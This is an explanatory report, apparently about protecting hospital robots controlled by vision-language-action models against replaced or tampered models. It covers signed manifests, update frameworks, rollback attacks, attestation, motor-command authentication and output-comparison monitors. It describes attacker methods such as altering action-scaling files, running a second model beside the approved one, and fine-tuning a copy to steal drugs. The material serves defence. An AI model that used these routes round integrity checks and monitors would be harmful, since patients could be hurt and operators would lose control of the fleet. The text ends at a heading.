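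A model consists of several files, so the manufacturer signs a manifest, which lists each file's name and its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The robot first checks the manifest's signature, then computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the list. Under *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, a model is valid only if every file matches.

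*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for these manifests, which has existed since June 2025. The signature is a separate file kept with the model, so publishers don't have to repackage their weights. They can sign with an ordinary company certificate, a bare key or, so they don't have to manage long-lived keys, a service called Sigstore.

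A valid signature means only that somebody signed the files. An attacker could sign a replacement model with their own key, and the signature would be valid. The robot therefore needs a fixed list of accepted signers, and it must check the signer before it checks the files.

### What the manifest has to cover

An operating model is more than its weights, and a change to any of these parts could be enough for an attack:

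| Part | Rough size | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | 14 GB | Replace the robot's behaviour entirely |
| Add-on weights | Half a megabyte or more | Redirect the robot, or add a hidden trigger |
| System prompt | A few kilobytes | Give the robot new standing orders |
| Action scaling | Under a kilobyte | Make movements too fast, too long or backwards |
| Version of the software that runs the model | One line of text | Make the robot misread the model's outputs |

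Action scaling is the easiest of these to forget. Many VLAs output numbers between −1 and 1, and a settings file converts them into physical units. Suppose that robot 2117 calculates the speed of its hand as v = s × u, where u is the model's output and s is 0.5 metres per second. To bring a tray to a patient, the model outputs 0.4 and the hand moves at 0.2 metres per second. If an attacker changes s to 5, the same output moves the hand at 2 metres per second. The hand would then hit the patient with 100 times as much energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. The fingerprint of the weights would still match, because the attacker changed only the settings file.

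A speed limit in the safety envelope should catch that change, but it would not catch a change of sign. If s is −0.5, the hand moves at the normal speed in the wrong direction. When the model detects that the hand is too far to the right, it commands a movement to the left, but the hand goes further right, so each correction increases the error.

The software version matters for similar reasons. A model might output joint angles in radians while an older version of the robot's software expects degrees. One radian is about 57 degrees, so the arm would barely move. If the model used degrees and the software expected radians, the arm would try to turn much too far. Both the model and the software could have valid signatures, and only a manifest that lists which versions belong together would rule out the mismatch.

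Maruseac and colleagues write that one OMS signature can cover items including weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which convert text into numbers for the model) and datasets. It can also cover standing instructions. Nvidia's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes using the same format to sign whole folders of written instructions and scripts for AI agents. The format also has an optional section for custom fields, which was not yet supported in June 2025. The planned additions included the model's version and the hardware used.

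If the robot's software automatically loads any adapter it finds in the model's folder, an attacker can add a new one without changing any file listed in the manifest. The robot therefore has to reject unlisted files as well as altered ones. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model repositories do the same with uploads.

Some settings legitimately differ between robots. Robot 2117 may need small corrections because its elbow joint sits half a degree off, and its ward names apply only to its own hospital. The manufacturer cannot put these settings in a manifest for the whole fleet. The hospital could sign a second, smaller manifest for them, but it would then have to protect its own private key.

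### From the manufacturer's key to the robot

If one key on one server signs every update, whoever steals that key controls the fleet. The Update Framework, a design for software updates that dates from late 2009, divides the work among several keys. Its specification has four main roles:

- The *root* role lists which keys the robot should trust for the other roles.
- The *targets* role signs a list of the available files with their sizes and fingerprints.
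- The *snapshot* role signs a list of the current version numbers of those lists.
- The *timestamp* role regularly signs a short, dated statement of which snapshot is the latest.

A server has to sign the timestamps automatically, so the timestamp key stays online. Someone who stole it could do little harm, because they couldn't use it to approve a new file. The other keys belong on machines without a network connection.

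The framework also lets a role require several signatures. Suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a figure invented for illustration. If one key is enough to sign an update, an attacker obtains it about one year in 100. If the robot requires signatures from two of three keys, the attacker obtains enough keys only about one year in 3,400. The second result assumes that the thefts are independent, so three keys stored in the same place would give much less protection.

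Uptane adapts this design for vehicles, and its standard mentions medical devices as another possible use. Uptane adds a second source of approval. The image repository holds the software and is mainly under human control. The director repository is an automated service that tells each vehicle which software to install. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if signed information from both repositories describes the same file.

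In the hospital, the fleet console could act as the director. An update to version 12 of the model would then go like this:

1. The manufacturer tests version 12 and computes the fingerprints. Two release engineers sign the list of files with offline keys.
2. The hospital's console signs an instruction assigning version 12 to robot 2117.
3. The robot obtains the time from a secure source, then checks the signatures, expiry dates and version numbers from both repositories.
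4. It confirms that the console's instruction matches the manufacturer's list, and that the model suits its type of hardware.
5. It downloads the files, stopping if they exceed the listed sizes, and computes their fingerprints.
6. It installs the model while parked and sends the console a signed report of what it installed.
7. Just before loading the weights into memory, it checks the files again.

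This arrangement would greatly weaken one of the easiest attacks on the fleet, which is to use a stolen console login. The attacker could still choose which approved model each robot installs, but could not introduce one that the manufacturer had never signed. The hardware check in the fourth step would also keep the hospital's robots from installing a genuine model that the same manufacturer had made for warehouse arms.

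Uptane assumes an attacker may take over one of its two repositories but not both. A manufacturer that ran them on the same servers with the same administrators would lose most of the benefit of having two. The standard also allows small computers in a vehicle to check only the director's information and rely on the main computer for the rest. The computer that runs a 7-billion-parameter model is powerful enough for the full check, but the circuit that drives the arm's motors might not be.

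### Old models with valid signatures

Signatures alone cannot prevent a rollback to a faulty model, such as an earlier version that sometimes mistakes a closed glass door for an open one. Uptane therefore recommends a release counter, which goes up with each new version. The robot stores the last number and rejects any model with a lower one. Because the counter appears in the information from both repositories, it can prevent a rollback even when an attacker controls the director repository.

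An attacker can also try to keep a robot on an old model by blocking information about newer ones. The Update Framework calls this a freeze attack and uses timestamps to expose it. If they expire after a week, a robot that receives only old ones will detect the problem within a week. It then stops the update and reports the problem, but keeps running its current model. This works only if the robot's clock is right, because an attacker who set it back could make an expired timestamp look current.

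Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls timestamps "by far the most controversial part" of the framework, because they need constant re-signing to address a fairly narrow threat. That threat matters more for a robot whose old model is known to hit doors.

A third trick is to combine genuine files from different releases, such as the weights from version 12 and the action scaling from version 9. If the manufacturer signed each file separately, every signature would be valid. Signing a single manifest for the whole model prevents this, and the framework's snapshots prevent it for files that the manufacturer has to release separately.

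Programmers can get the details of these protections wrong. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, records that a Go-language implementation of The Update Framework checked for rollback incorrectly, so a remote attacker could make it install older software. The robot also has to store the counter where an attacker cannot reset it, because someone with administrator access can change a number in an ordinary file.

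Protection against rollback can also get in the way of repairs. Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, recommends that robot buyers ask for a way to return to an earlier version, which would help a hospital if version 12 made its robots drop blood samples. The manufacturer can provide this while keeping rollback protection by releasing version 11's weights again as version 13, with a new signature and a higher counter. That takes time, however, and the hospital would want the old model back the same day. It could ask for the re-signed copy in advance and keep it ready.

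### Between the check and the use

Even a perfect check applies only to the moment it runs. If a robot verifies its weights at 6:00 and loads them at 6:05, an attacker can swap the file at 6:03 and the robot will load the wrong model. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model right after download and again immediately before loading, which narrows the gap but doesn't quite close it.

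A robot could close this gap by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and running the same copy. But hashing a 14 GB file at 500 megabytes per second would add 28 seconds to every start. Some programs also read parts of a large file only when they need them, so there is no single moment when the whole model is in memory and ready to check.

A hash tree lets the robot check each part as it reads it. The manufacturer divides the 14 GB file into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), which makes about 3.4 million blocks, and computes a fingerprint of each. One block has room for 128 fingerprints of 32 bytes, so the manufacturer packs the fingerprints into new blocks and hashes those in turn:

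| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 3,417,969 |
| First level of fingerprints | 26,703 |
| Second level | 209 |
| Third level | 2 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

Four levels can cover 268 million blocks, whereas three can cover only about 2.1 million (128³), which is too few. The manufacturer puts the fingerprint of the single top block in the signed manifest. The fingerprints at all levels take up about 110 MB in total, less than 1% of the size of the weights.

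When the robot reads a block of weights, it computes the block's fingerprint and compares it with the one stored a level above. It then checks the block containing that stored fingerprint in the same way, and so on up to the manifest. To verify one block of a 14 GB file, it hashes at most five blocks, or 20 KiB. In practice it hashes fewer, because it can keep the upper levels in memory after checking them once. The Linux feature dm-verity does this for a whole section of a disk. If an attacker swapped the weights at 6:03, the robot would get an error at 6:05, when it read the first altered block.

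The tree protects the weights only while the robot reads them from disk. It does not detect later changes in working memory, and a delivery robot might run for weeks between restarts. The attacker could also alter the checking program so that it approves everything. Preventing that requires checking the program itself, starting from hardware when the robot boots.

Where the model runs on a policy server, the server has to do all of this, and the robot cannot tell whether it has.

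### What a valid signature does not show

A signature shows that the files are the ones the holder of a certain key signed, not that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a model with a backdoor can have a valid signature. The coalition suggests also signing claims about the model, such as a test score. The hospital can then find out who made a claim if it later proves false.

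A signature also doesn't show that the right person used the key. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* describes CVE-2026-1442, a flaw in the protection of some robots' firmware packages. Attackers could obtain the encryption keys and make altered firmware that passed the robot's integrity checks. Encryption is a poor substitute for a signature here because a robot must hold the secret key to decrypt a package, so anyone who extracts the key from one robot may be able to make packages for the others. With a signature, the robot holds only the public key.

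A manufacturer that has planned ahead can recover from the theft of one key. Under The Update Framework, the root role signs a new list of trusted keys that leaves out the stolen one. A new root list needs enough signatures from both the old and new root keys, so robots that have been switched off for a year can follow the changes one by one. If attackers steal enough root keys to sign their own list, the specification advises assuming that they have already installed malware, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. Someone would then have to visit each robot in a fleet of 5,000.

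Sigstore reduces the risk of theft by using certificates that soon expire, and it records signatures in a public log. Google (2025) explains that anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files, so a manufacturer could discover a signature that it never made. But someone has to check the log, and robots may have installed the malicious model before anyone finds the signature.

The hardest case is when a legitimate signer follows the correct procedure but signs the wrong update. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, and added malicious code to updates for Orion, its network management software. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, so their signatures were valid, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

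The Coalition for Secure AI mentions SolarWinds as an example of leaked signing keys, but the attackers didn't need the key, because the company signed their code for them. Replacing a stolen key stops further forgeries, but it would not have helped SolarWinds while the attackers were still in the build system, because the company would have signed the same malicious code with the new key. Requiring two engineers to sign would not have helped much either, unless one of them had an independent way to examine the update.

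Uptane excludes this problem and malware inside a trusted package from its scope, and advises manufacturers to combine it with tools that protect the build process. Google likewise says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Tampering is easier to detect in model weights than in ordinary software. Finished weights can stay the same from the end of training until they reach the robot, so they can be compared directly, whereas a build system turns source code into a different file. The coalition recommends signing the weights as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the two fingerprints differ, someone has changed the file in between. This comparison doesn't work if the manufacturer compresses the weights to fit the robot, because compression legitimately changes every fingerprint. Someone would then have to repeat the compression on a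 separate machine and check that the result matches.

A signature from even an honest and careful manufacturer shows that it released version 12, but the hospital may not have agreed to install it. Under the Uptane arrangement, the hospital gives its own approval through the console. Without a similar approval step, if a robot accepts anything the manufacturer has signed, the manufacturer decides which model the robot runs.

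### Who signs and checks model weights in 2026?

Nvidia has gone further than other large publishers in signing its models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, partly because of the risk of physical harm to people. Nvidia signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover changes made between training and signing.

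Customers mostly have to check the signature themselves. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums. This catches damaged downloads, and some attacks if the list of checksums is trustworthy. To verify the signature, the user must separately download the model, the signature and Nvidia's public certificate, then run a command. In Nvidia's instructions, all three files come from its catalogue, NGC. An attacker who controlled the catalogue might therefore supply a fake model with a matching signature and certificate, so a careful hospital would get the certificate once, confirm it by another route and store it on its robots.

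Publishers can also sign models they keep in someone else's repository. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) says the company has signed all its Command models on Hugging Face, though these are language models and don't control robots directly. An OpenSSF case study describes a model repository that verifies signatures automatically and marks the models as "signed". The mark helps someone choosing a model on a web page, but it doesn't protect a robot that later loads a changed copy from its own disk.

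There is little evidence on whether robots verify their models. The common options in Hugging Face's guide to running models with LeRobot include no signature check. Searches found no documentation from robot manufacturers on whether their robots verify the weights before loading them. Some manufacturers may have this check without publishing it, and others may sign the firmware but not the model. VicOne, which sells security products, claims that most organisations using AI-controlled robots do not check the integrity of the weights, but it offers no survey to support this.

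Before buying a robot, a hospital can test whether it checks its model files. The hospital can ask for a test robot, change one byte in the weights file and restart the machine. If the robot starts as usual, it is not checking that file. The hospital should then restore the byte and repeat the test with the action-scaling file, with nobody standing near the arm.

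## Can a robot prove which model is controlling it?

A robot can give good evidence of which model files it has loaded if it has a chip that an attacker's software cannot alter. Showing that those files produced a particular movement of the arm is much harder.

A robot's check on its weights is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it. A second program can check the first, but then the second needs checking too, so the chain of checks has to start with something an attacker cannot change.

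### Secure boot and measured boot

That starting point is the root of trust, a component that everyone assumes to be correct, usually in hardware. In robot 2117, it might be a few kilobytes of start-up code fixed in the processor at the factory, plus a security chip holding a secret key that no software can read.

Under secure boot, the start-up code checks the next program's signature and runs the program only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. *From bits to atoms* points out that this chain covers the programs that start the machine, whereas a VLA's weights usually load later and need a separate check. A hospital whose supplier advertises secure boot should therefore ask whether the robot also checks the weights.

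Measured boot records which programs start but does not block any of them. Each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before starting it, and adds that fingerprint to a register in a security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can change the register only by having the chip replace the current value R with H(R ‖ m), where m is the new fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two values, and H is a hash function.

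This makes the record very hard to falsify. If an attacker replaces the third program in the chain, the second records the replacement's fingerprint before the replacement runs. The replacement can add more entries, but it cannot restore the register to the expected value without breaking the hash function. Restarting the robot clears the register, but recording then starts again from the root of trust.

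Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can extend the record to ordinary files by fingerprinting them as programs open them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that proving a model's version requires including the model file in these measurements, which not all deployments do. If 2117's record covered the operating system but not the 14 GB of weights, it would show no sign of a disembodiment attack.

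### Remote attestation, step by step

Secure boot protects a robot that is offline, but it doesn't show the hospital what the robot has loaded. Remote attestation does, by giving a distant party signed evidence. *Privaros* (2020) applied it to delivery drones, which are similar to the hospital robot. The drone kept its private key and attestation software in a protected part of its processor, and the places it visited could check what it was running.

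For robot 2117, the exchange would go like this:

1. The hospital's server sends the robot a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The security chip reads its register, which depends on every fingerprint recorded since the robot started.
3. The chip signs the challenge and the register value together, using a private key that never leaves it.
4. The robot sends back the signature and a log of the individual fingerprints.
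5. The server checks that the signature came from 2117's chip. It then recalculates the register value from the log and compares each fingerprint with the approved manifests.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier answer. With the log, the hospital doesn't have to predict one final value that depends on every file and the loading order. 2117 can also have its own calibration file, because the server can compare that entry with the hospital's manifest and the rest with the manufacturer's. The fleet console could then show a model version based on this evidence instead of the text label that the attacker left in place.

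A robot can put a new signature on an old measurement. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes attestation for microcontrollers, the small chips that run sensors and simple machines. Their root of trust computes a new fingerprint of the whole program memory for every challenge, which is practical for a few dozen kilobytes. Robot 2117's weights take 28 seconds to hash, so it would more likely sign a fingerprint that it computed when it loaded the model, perhaps weeks earlier. That fingerprint would not reveal bits that somebody had flipped in memory since then.

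### When the evidence is too old to use

If 2117 fails the check, the hospital cannot rely on telling it to stop, because the replacement model may ignore the order. Instead, the doors, lifts and medicine store have to deny it access, so they need recent evidence of which model is controlling the robot before it arrives.

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied this problem at a traffic light. An emergency vehicle asks for right of way, and a roadside computer has to decide before the vehicle reaches the junction. The time available is D = d/v, where d is the distance and v is the speed. The decision counts as valid only if three conditions hold:

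- The attestation shows no tampering.
- The decision takes no longer than D.
- The evidence is no older than a chosen limit when the decision is made.

The researchers combined a driving simulator with a real TPM and Linux's measurement software. A model without the security delays would have permitted the request at every combination of distance, speed and evidence age they examined. With the measured delays included, the request would have been permitted at only three quarters of those combinations, and every refusal was due to old evidence.

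The age limit equals D. When evidence is collected before the request, its age at the time of the decision is always greater than the time the decision took, so any late decision also counts as stale. Lateness would therefore never appear in the log as the reason, and an engineer might try to fix the wrong thing.

The same arithmetic applies to a pharmacy door. Suppose 2117 is 10 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second, the door takes half a second to decide, and it accepts evidence up to 10 seconds old. If the hospital attests each robot once a minute, a robot arriving at a random moment gets in only about 16% of the time. Attesting every 5 seconds solves this, but for 5,000 robots it means 1,000 checks a second. Having the door send its own challenge when a robot approaches would probably be better.

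The traffic-light experiment attested the roadside computer, but its identity check did not cover the case that matters most here, a registered vehicle whose firmware someone had replaced.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that a software agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Showing that the right model is installed leaves two more things to establish.

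| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This is robot 2117 | A signature from a key held in its chip | The real 2117 is running an attacker's model |
| It has stored and loaded the approved model | Measured boot that covers the model files, plus remote attestation | Another model is running beside the approved one |
| The approved model produced this output from this input | Proof of execution, protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof | The output never reaches the motors |
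| The motors obeyed that output | A low-level controller that rejects commands from anywhere else | The approved model itself is bad, or someone has misled it |

An attacker could exploit the gaps between these claims by leaving the approved model loaded on 2117 while a second model on the same computer sent commands to the arm. The hospital's robot would still pass every attestation because it would be the right robot with the right files, even though the wrong model was controlling it.

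### Showing that the approved model did the calculation

Proof of execution extends attestation from the files on a device to a calculation the device has performed. The root of trust signs the program, its input, its output and the challenge together, but only if the program ran from start to finish without interference.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) implements this for neural networks on microcontrollers. It uses Arm's TrustZone-M, which divides a chip into a small protected part and a larger ordinary part. The 76 KB image classifier did not fit in the 64 KB of protected memory, so it runs in ordinary memory. The protected part blocks other software from that memory, checks the fingerprint of the code and model, and signs the result. The program covered by the proof also reads the camera, so malware elsewhere on the chip cannot substitute a false image.

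Classifying an image took 1,160.93 milliseconds without this protection and 1,161.76 with it, an increase of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. That figure excludes the 230 milliseconds needed to sign each result, because the system used for comparison would have had to sign its results too. A robot that signs nothing today would take about 231 milliseconds longer per image, or 20%. Setting up a session took about another half second.

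The researchers also tried several attacks, including reading the protected memory and replaying an old request. The chip blocked every attack, but they tried each type only once and did not consider physical attacks. The robot's 14 GB model is also about 180,000 times larger than the one they used.

Another drawback for robots is that the chip disables interrupts during the calculation to keep other software from interfering, so it can do nothing else for more than a second. A hand moving at 0.2 metres per second would travel 23 centimetres in that time, and the chip could not respond if the hand touched someone.

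Joia Neto and colleagues had already designed a system to address this conflict. The operating system can pause the calculation for an urgent task, while the protected part checks that nothing alters the program's code, data or order of steps. The protected part also records where each pause happened and how long it lasted, so the verifier can judge whether a delay was harmful. They report a relatively small overhead for a prototype on a single-core microcontroller.

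Larger models need more protected memory. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing versions of TrustZone typically set aside 16 to 64 MiB. That is less than 1% of what 2117's weights would need. The team instead used a newer Arm design, the Confidential Computing Architecture, whose protected areas can use as much memory as the machine has. Nobody had yet released a chip with this design, so they ran an image-recognition model in a simulator and counted instructions instead of measuring time. The model needed about 1.7 times as many instructions in a protected area as in an ordinary virtual machine. This was an early sign that the approach could work, but it should not be used to predict the speed of a robot in 2026.

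Later, VECODI brought verifiable inference to microcontrollers, and Kiri and colleagues cite another 2026 system that attests large generative models on Nvidia's H100, a server GPU. Robots' onboard computers, which fall between these two in computing power, have received less attention.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without relying on special hardware. Others can check it without seeing the private data behind the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this independence from chip makers as an advantage but says the main problem is the computation needed to produce proofs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls that computation prohibitive and treats protected hardware as the efficient alternative. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such a proof also concerns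 a fixed piece of code and is not tied to a live running copy. Faster computers would not fix this, so the hospital could hold a valid proof about the approved model without knowing whether 2117 was using it.

Repeating the calculation would be simpler. The hospital could save some of 2117's camera images and outputs, run the approved model on the same images, and compare the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that small differences between types of hardware can change a result, so this kind of check requires removing them. Many VLAs also use random numbers to choose actions, so the robot would have to save those numbers too. The hospital would detect a mismatch only after the arm had moved, and an attacker who controlled the recordings could falsify them.

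### GPUs, policy servers and cloud services

A VLA does most of its calculations on a GPU or another accelerator, and protecting the main processor doesn't automatically protect the accelerator. Kiri and colleagues point out that ordinary software usually manages the accelerators on small devices. A robot could therefore measure the approved weights correctly and then load different ones into its accelerator.

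Researchers are starting to address this. Siby and colleagues cite Acai, a system that gives Arm's newer protected areas secure access to accelerators. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for programs split between a CPU and a GPU. Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes through its instructions. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can reveal an attacker who hijacks a program without changing its file, which ordinary attestation cannot do.

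Chilese and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise unusual paths, and it caught 40 real attacks on embedded software. In a further test with artificial attacks, it raised a false alarm on 3.19% of normal runs. At that rate, checking each of the 5,000 hospital robots once an hour would produce about 3,800 false alarms a day.

Even a perfect record of the program's execution path would be poor evidence of which model was running, because two models with the same design carry out nearly the same instructions in the same order and differ in the numbers they multiply. Control-flow attestation would therefore need to be combined with a fingerprint of the weights.

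A policy server may be easier to attest than the robot it controls, because some server GPUs can produce signed evidence about themselves. The hospital would also have 250 GPUs to check instead of 5,000 robots. Each robot would then have to challenge its server, compare the answer with the approved manifest, and refuse to move if they did not match.

Customers of cloud services have less evidence of which model is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer protected execution through the interfaces that customers use to query models, although both companies sell the underlying technology for other purposes. The paper estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for protected inference within two to three years by adapting their existing technology. Until then, a hospital that wants attestation could rent a protected machine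 and run its own copy of a model there.

### Making the motors obey only the approved model

Proving that the approved model chose an action is of little use if the motors accept commands from anyone. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites surveys showing that many industrial devices accept commands with weak authentication or none. To prevent this, the low-level controller would have to reject every command that did not come from the attested model. Searches found no published design that does this for a named model, and therefore no measurement of the delay it would add.

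The closest design is probably a guard for household and office devices. *The SA4P Framework* (De Vaere, Stöger and colleagues, 2024) places a small component between a device's software and its sensors and motors, and blocks all access by default. Before the software can move anything, the guard issues a numbered request with an authentication code, which the software forwards to a trusted manager, such as a server in the building. If the manager approves, the guard opens access for a limited time. The guard can be a separate chip or a program in the protected part of an existing one.

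This would limit an attacker who had taken over all of 2117's ordinary software. But the manager approves access to the arm without knowing which model will use it. If the replacement model asked to use the arm during a normal delivery, the manager would have no reason to refuse. De Vaere and colleagues suggest adding remote attestation for more security, and a hospital could combine the two as follows:

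1. The hospital's server attests 2117 and confirms that it has loaded the approved model.
2. It sends a temporary key to the protected part of the robot's computer and to the motor controller.
3. The protected part attaches a code to each batch of actions from the approved model, calculated from the key, the actions and a counter.
4. The motor controller recalculates the code and discards the batch if it doesn't match or if the counter has not gone up.

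The codes should add very little delay, because each one needs only a few hash calculations, which should take less than a millisecond even on a microcontroller. In *The Gate, Not the Cache* (2026), a real robot arm received eight actions at a time and took 800 milliseconds to carry them out, while the model needed 98 to 126 milliseconds to produce the next batch. That schedule leaves enough time even for a signature as slow as VECODI's.

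Repeating the full attestation for every batch would be riskier. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) puts one round trip with server processors at more than 200 milliseconds, and proposes checking once every 60 seconds in healthcare. That round trip would fit between the 800-millisecond batches but not into the 100-millisecond cycle of the cloud-controlled robots described earlier. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) shows that delay can sharply reduce performance. In tests where the scene kept changing, robots completed about 88% of tasks when decisions took up to five times the minimum time, 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty.

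The third step of the combined design is the difficult one. If ordinary software can give the protected part any list of joint positions and get a valid code back, the attacker's model can too. The protected part needs its own evidence that the list came from the approved model, which again depends on solving the GPU problem. Until someone solves it, the codes would stop commands from another machine on the robot's network but not from a second model on the same computer.

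Other designs check the commands rather than their source. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) used TrustZone to keep malicious commands from reaching motors. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) applied a similar idea to a robot arm and a four-rotor drone, using a protected component to check that each motor signal was within an expected range. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) checks whether each action belongs to a mission that an authorised person has signed. It should stop 2117 from taking morphine to the loading bay if the signed mission was a delivery to ward 4. It would not reveal that a different model was making the delivery, and its cryptographic guarantees do not cover perception errors, such as picking up the wrong box.

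### Locking a model to a chip

One way to lock a model to a chip is to encrypt the model so that only a chip with the right key can read it. VECODI does this for part of its classifier. This makes the model harder to steal, but it does not by itself stop the chip from running another model.

Protecting against replacement requires a chip that runs only the approved model. The most direct design would store the weights in read-only memory, which software cannot rewrite. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* examines this kind of storage for language models on robots, although its aim is to make them faster. It compares the area whole models would need with 858 square millimetres, about the largest chip a factory can print in one exposure, so chip size is a serious constraint.

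Fixed weights would also be hard to update. To keep up with Google DeepMind's recent pace of releases, the hospital would have to replace the chips in 5,000 robots every three or four months. The chip would not protect the system prompt, adapters stored in ordinary memory or the setting that controls whether the robot uses a policy server instead. Read-only storage might suit a small model that rarely changes, such as one that decides when the robot must stop.

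### Trusting the chip and keeping up with updates

Attackers with physical access have broken several kinds of protected hardware, so a robot left overnight in an unlocked corridor gives weaker evidence than a server in a locked room. Poor configuration can also defeat the protection without a physical attack. *SMARM+* (2026) cites studies of TrustZone-M devices in which configuration errors and weak key storage led to practical attacks despite the security hardware.

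The hospital also has to trust the chip maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signature on an attestation report traces back to the processor's manufacturer. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing keys could make a fake chip that reports any model they choose. The hospital already relies on that company to make a processor that calculates correctly, but one theft of the keys could affect every customer at once, and the hospital would have no independent way to notice.

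Legitimate updates are likely to cause more everyday trouble. Each update changes the fingerprints, so the server will reject a robot running the new model until someone adds the new fingerprints to the approved list. *TinyMLOps* (2022) notes that developers often make several versions of a model for different devices, for example by storing the weights with less precision. If the hospital had three releases in use and four versions of each, it would need 12 approved fingerprints for the weights alone.

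If the manufacturer sent out version 12 before the hospital updated its list, all 5,000 robots could fail attestation overnight. Staff who had to get medicines to the wards might then switch the check off, which an attacker could exploit. An update can also cut a robot off from its keys. A TPM can be set to release a key only when its register holds an expected value, which helps keep the key from a replacement model. But an approved update also changes that value, so the robot would lose access to the key unless someone had prepared for the new one.

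The hospital can avoid most of this by approving the new fingerprints before the update begins and accepting both versions while the robots change over. During that period, a robot that reports version 11 may be waiting for its update, or an attacker may have rolled it back. The hospital therefore needs to set a date for removing version 11 from the list and find out why any robot is still running it after that.

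## Can monitoring detect a replaced model or limit what it does?

A hospital can also monitor its robots' behaviour, even if they have no security chip. A runtime monitor is a separate program or circuit that watches what the operating model does and can raise an alarm or intervene. It could help the hospital recognise that a model has changed, or limit what any model can make the robot do. Monitors detect careless replacements fairly well, but a careful attacker can leave no difference for them to detect. Limits are more dependable because they apply to every model, but they prevent only the harms that someone has managed to write down as a rule.

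### Comparing a model's outputs with the original's

Most research on detecting a changed model concerns cloud services that run language models. A provider can save money by secretly replacing the model it advertises with a smaller or compressed one, and its customers see only the answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts for both. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one). Let A be the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, B the average between two from the service, and C the average between one from each. The test calculates A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if the models are the same. If A and B are both 12 but C is only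 9, the result is 6.

The customer can test whether chance could explain a result of 6 by shuffling the answers between the two samples 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the customer concludes that the models differ.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compressed weights 77.4% of the time in the median case. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but detected swaps between two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 real services for serving something other than Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

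The fine-tuning result matters most for robots, because an attacker would probably start from a copy of the approved model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 samples. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the new data were computer code and the test used text from Wikipedia. An attacker who trained a copy of robot 2117's model to steal morphine might therefore unintentionally change how it delivers linen, too.

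Later tests are more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for each token, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the tokens. They look for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because a tiny change in the weights can then make one answer more likely. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test that uses only the outputs, and they tried it on 131 services.

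The cited incidents show why easy-to-run checks would be useful to the owner of a robot that depends on an AI service. In 2025, rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, on three occasions. The same year, faults at Anthropic degraded the answers of one of its models for weeks before anyone detected the faults, even though they affected 16% of requests at the peak.

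All of these tests use text. *AgentProv* (2026) comes closer to robots by comparing which tools a software agent chooses in standard situations. A hospital could similarly test a model that selects from prepared skills, by counting how often it chooses "open the gripper" or "drive to ward 4" in the same scene. A VLA's outputs are lists of numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so the hospital would have to group similar movements before counting them.

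### How many observations does a test need?

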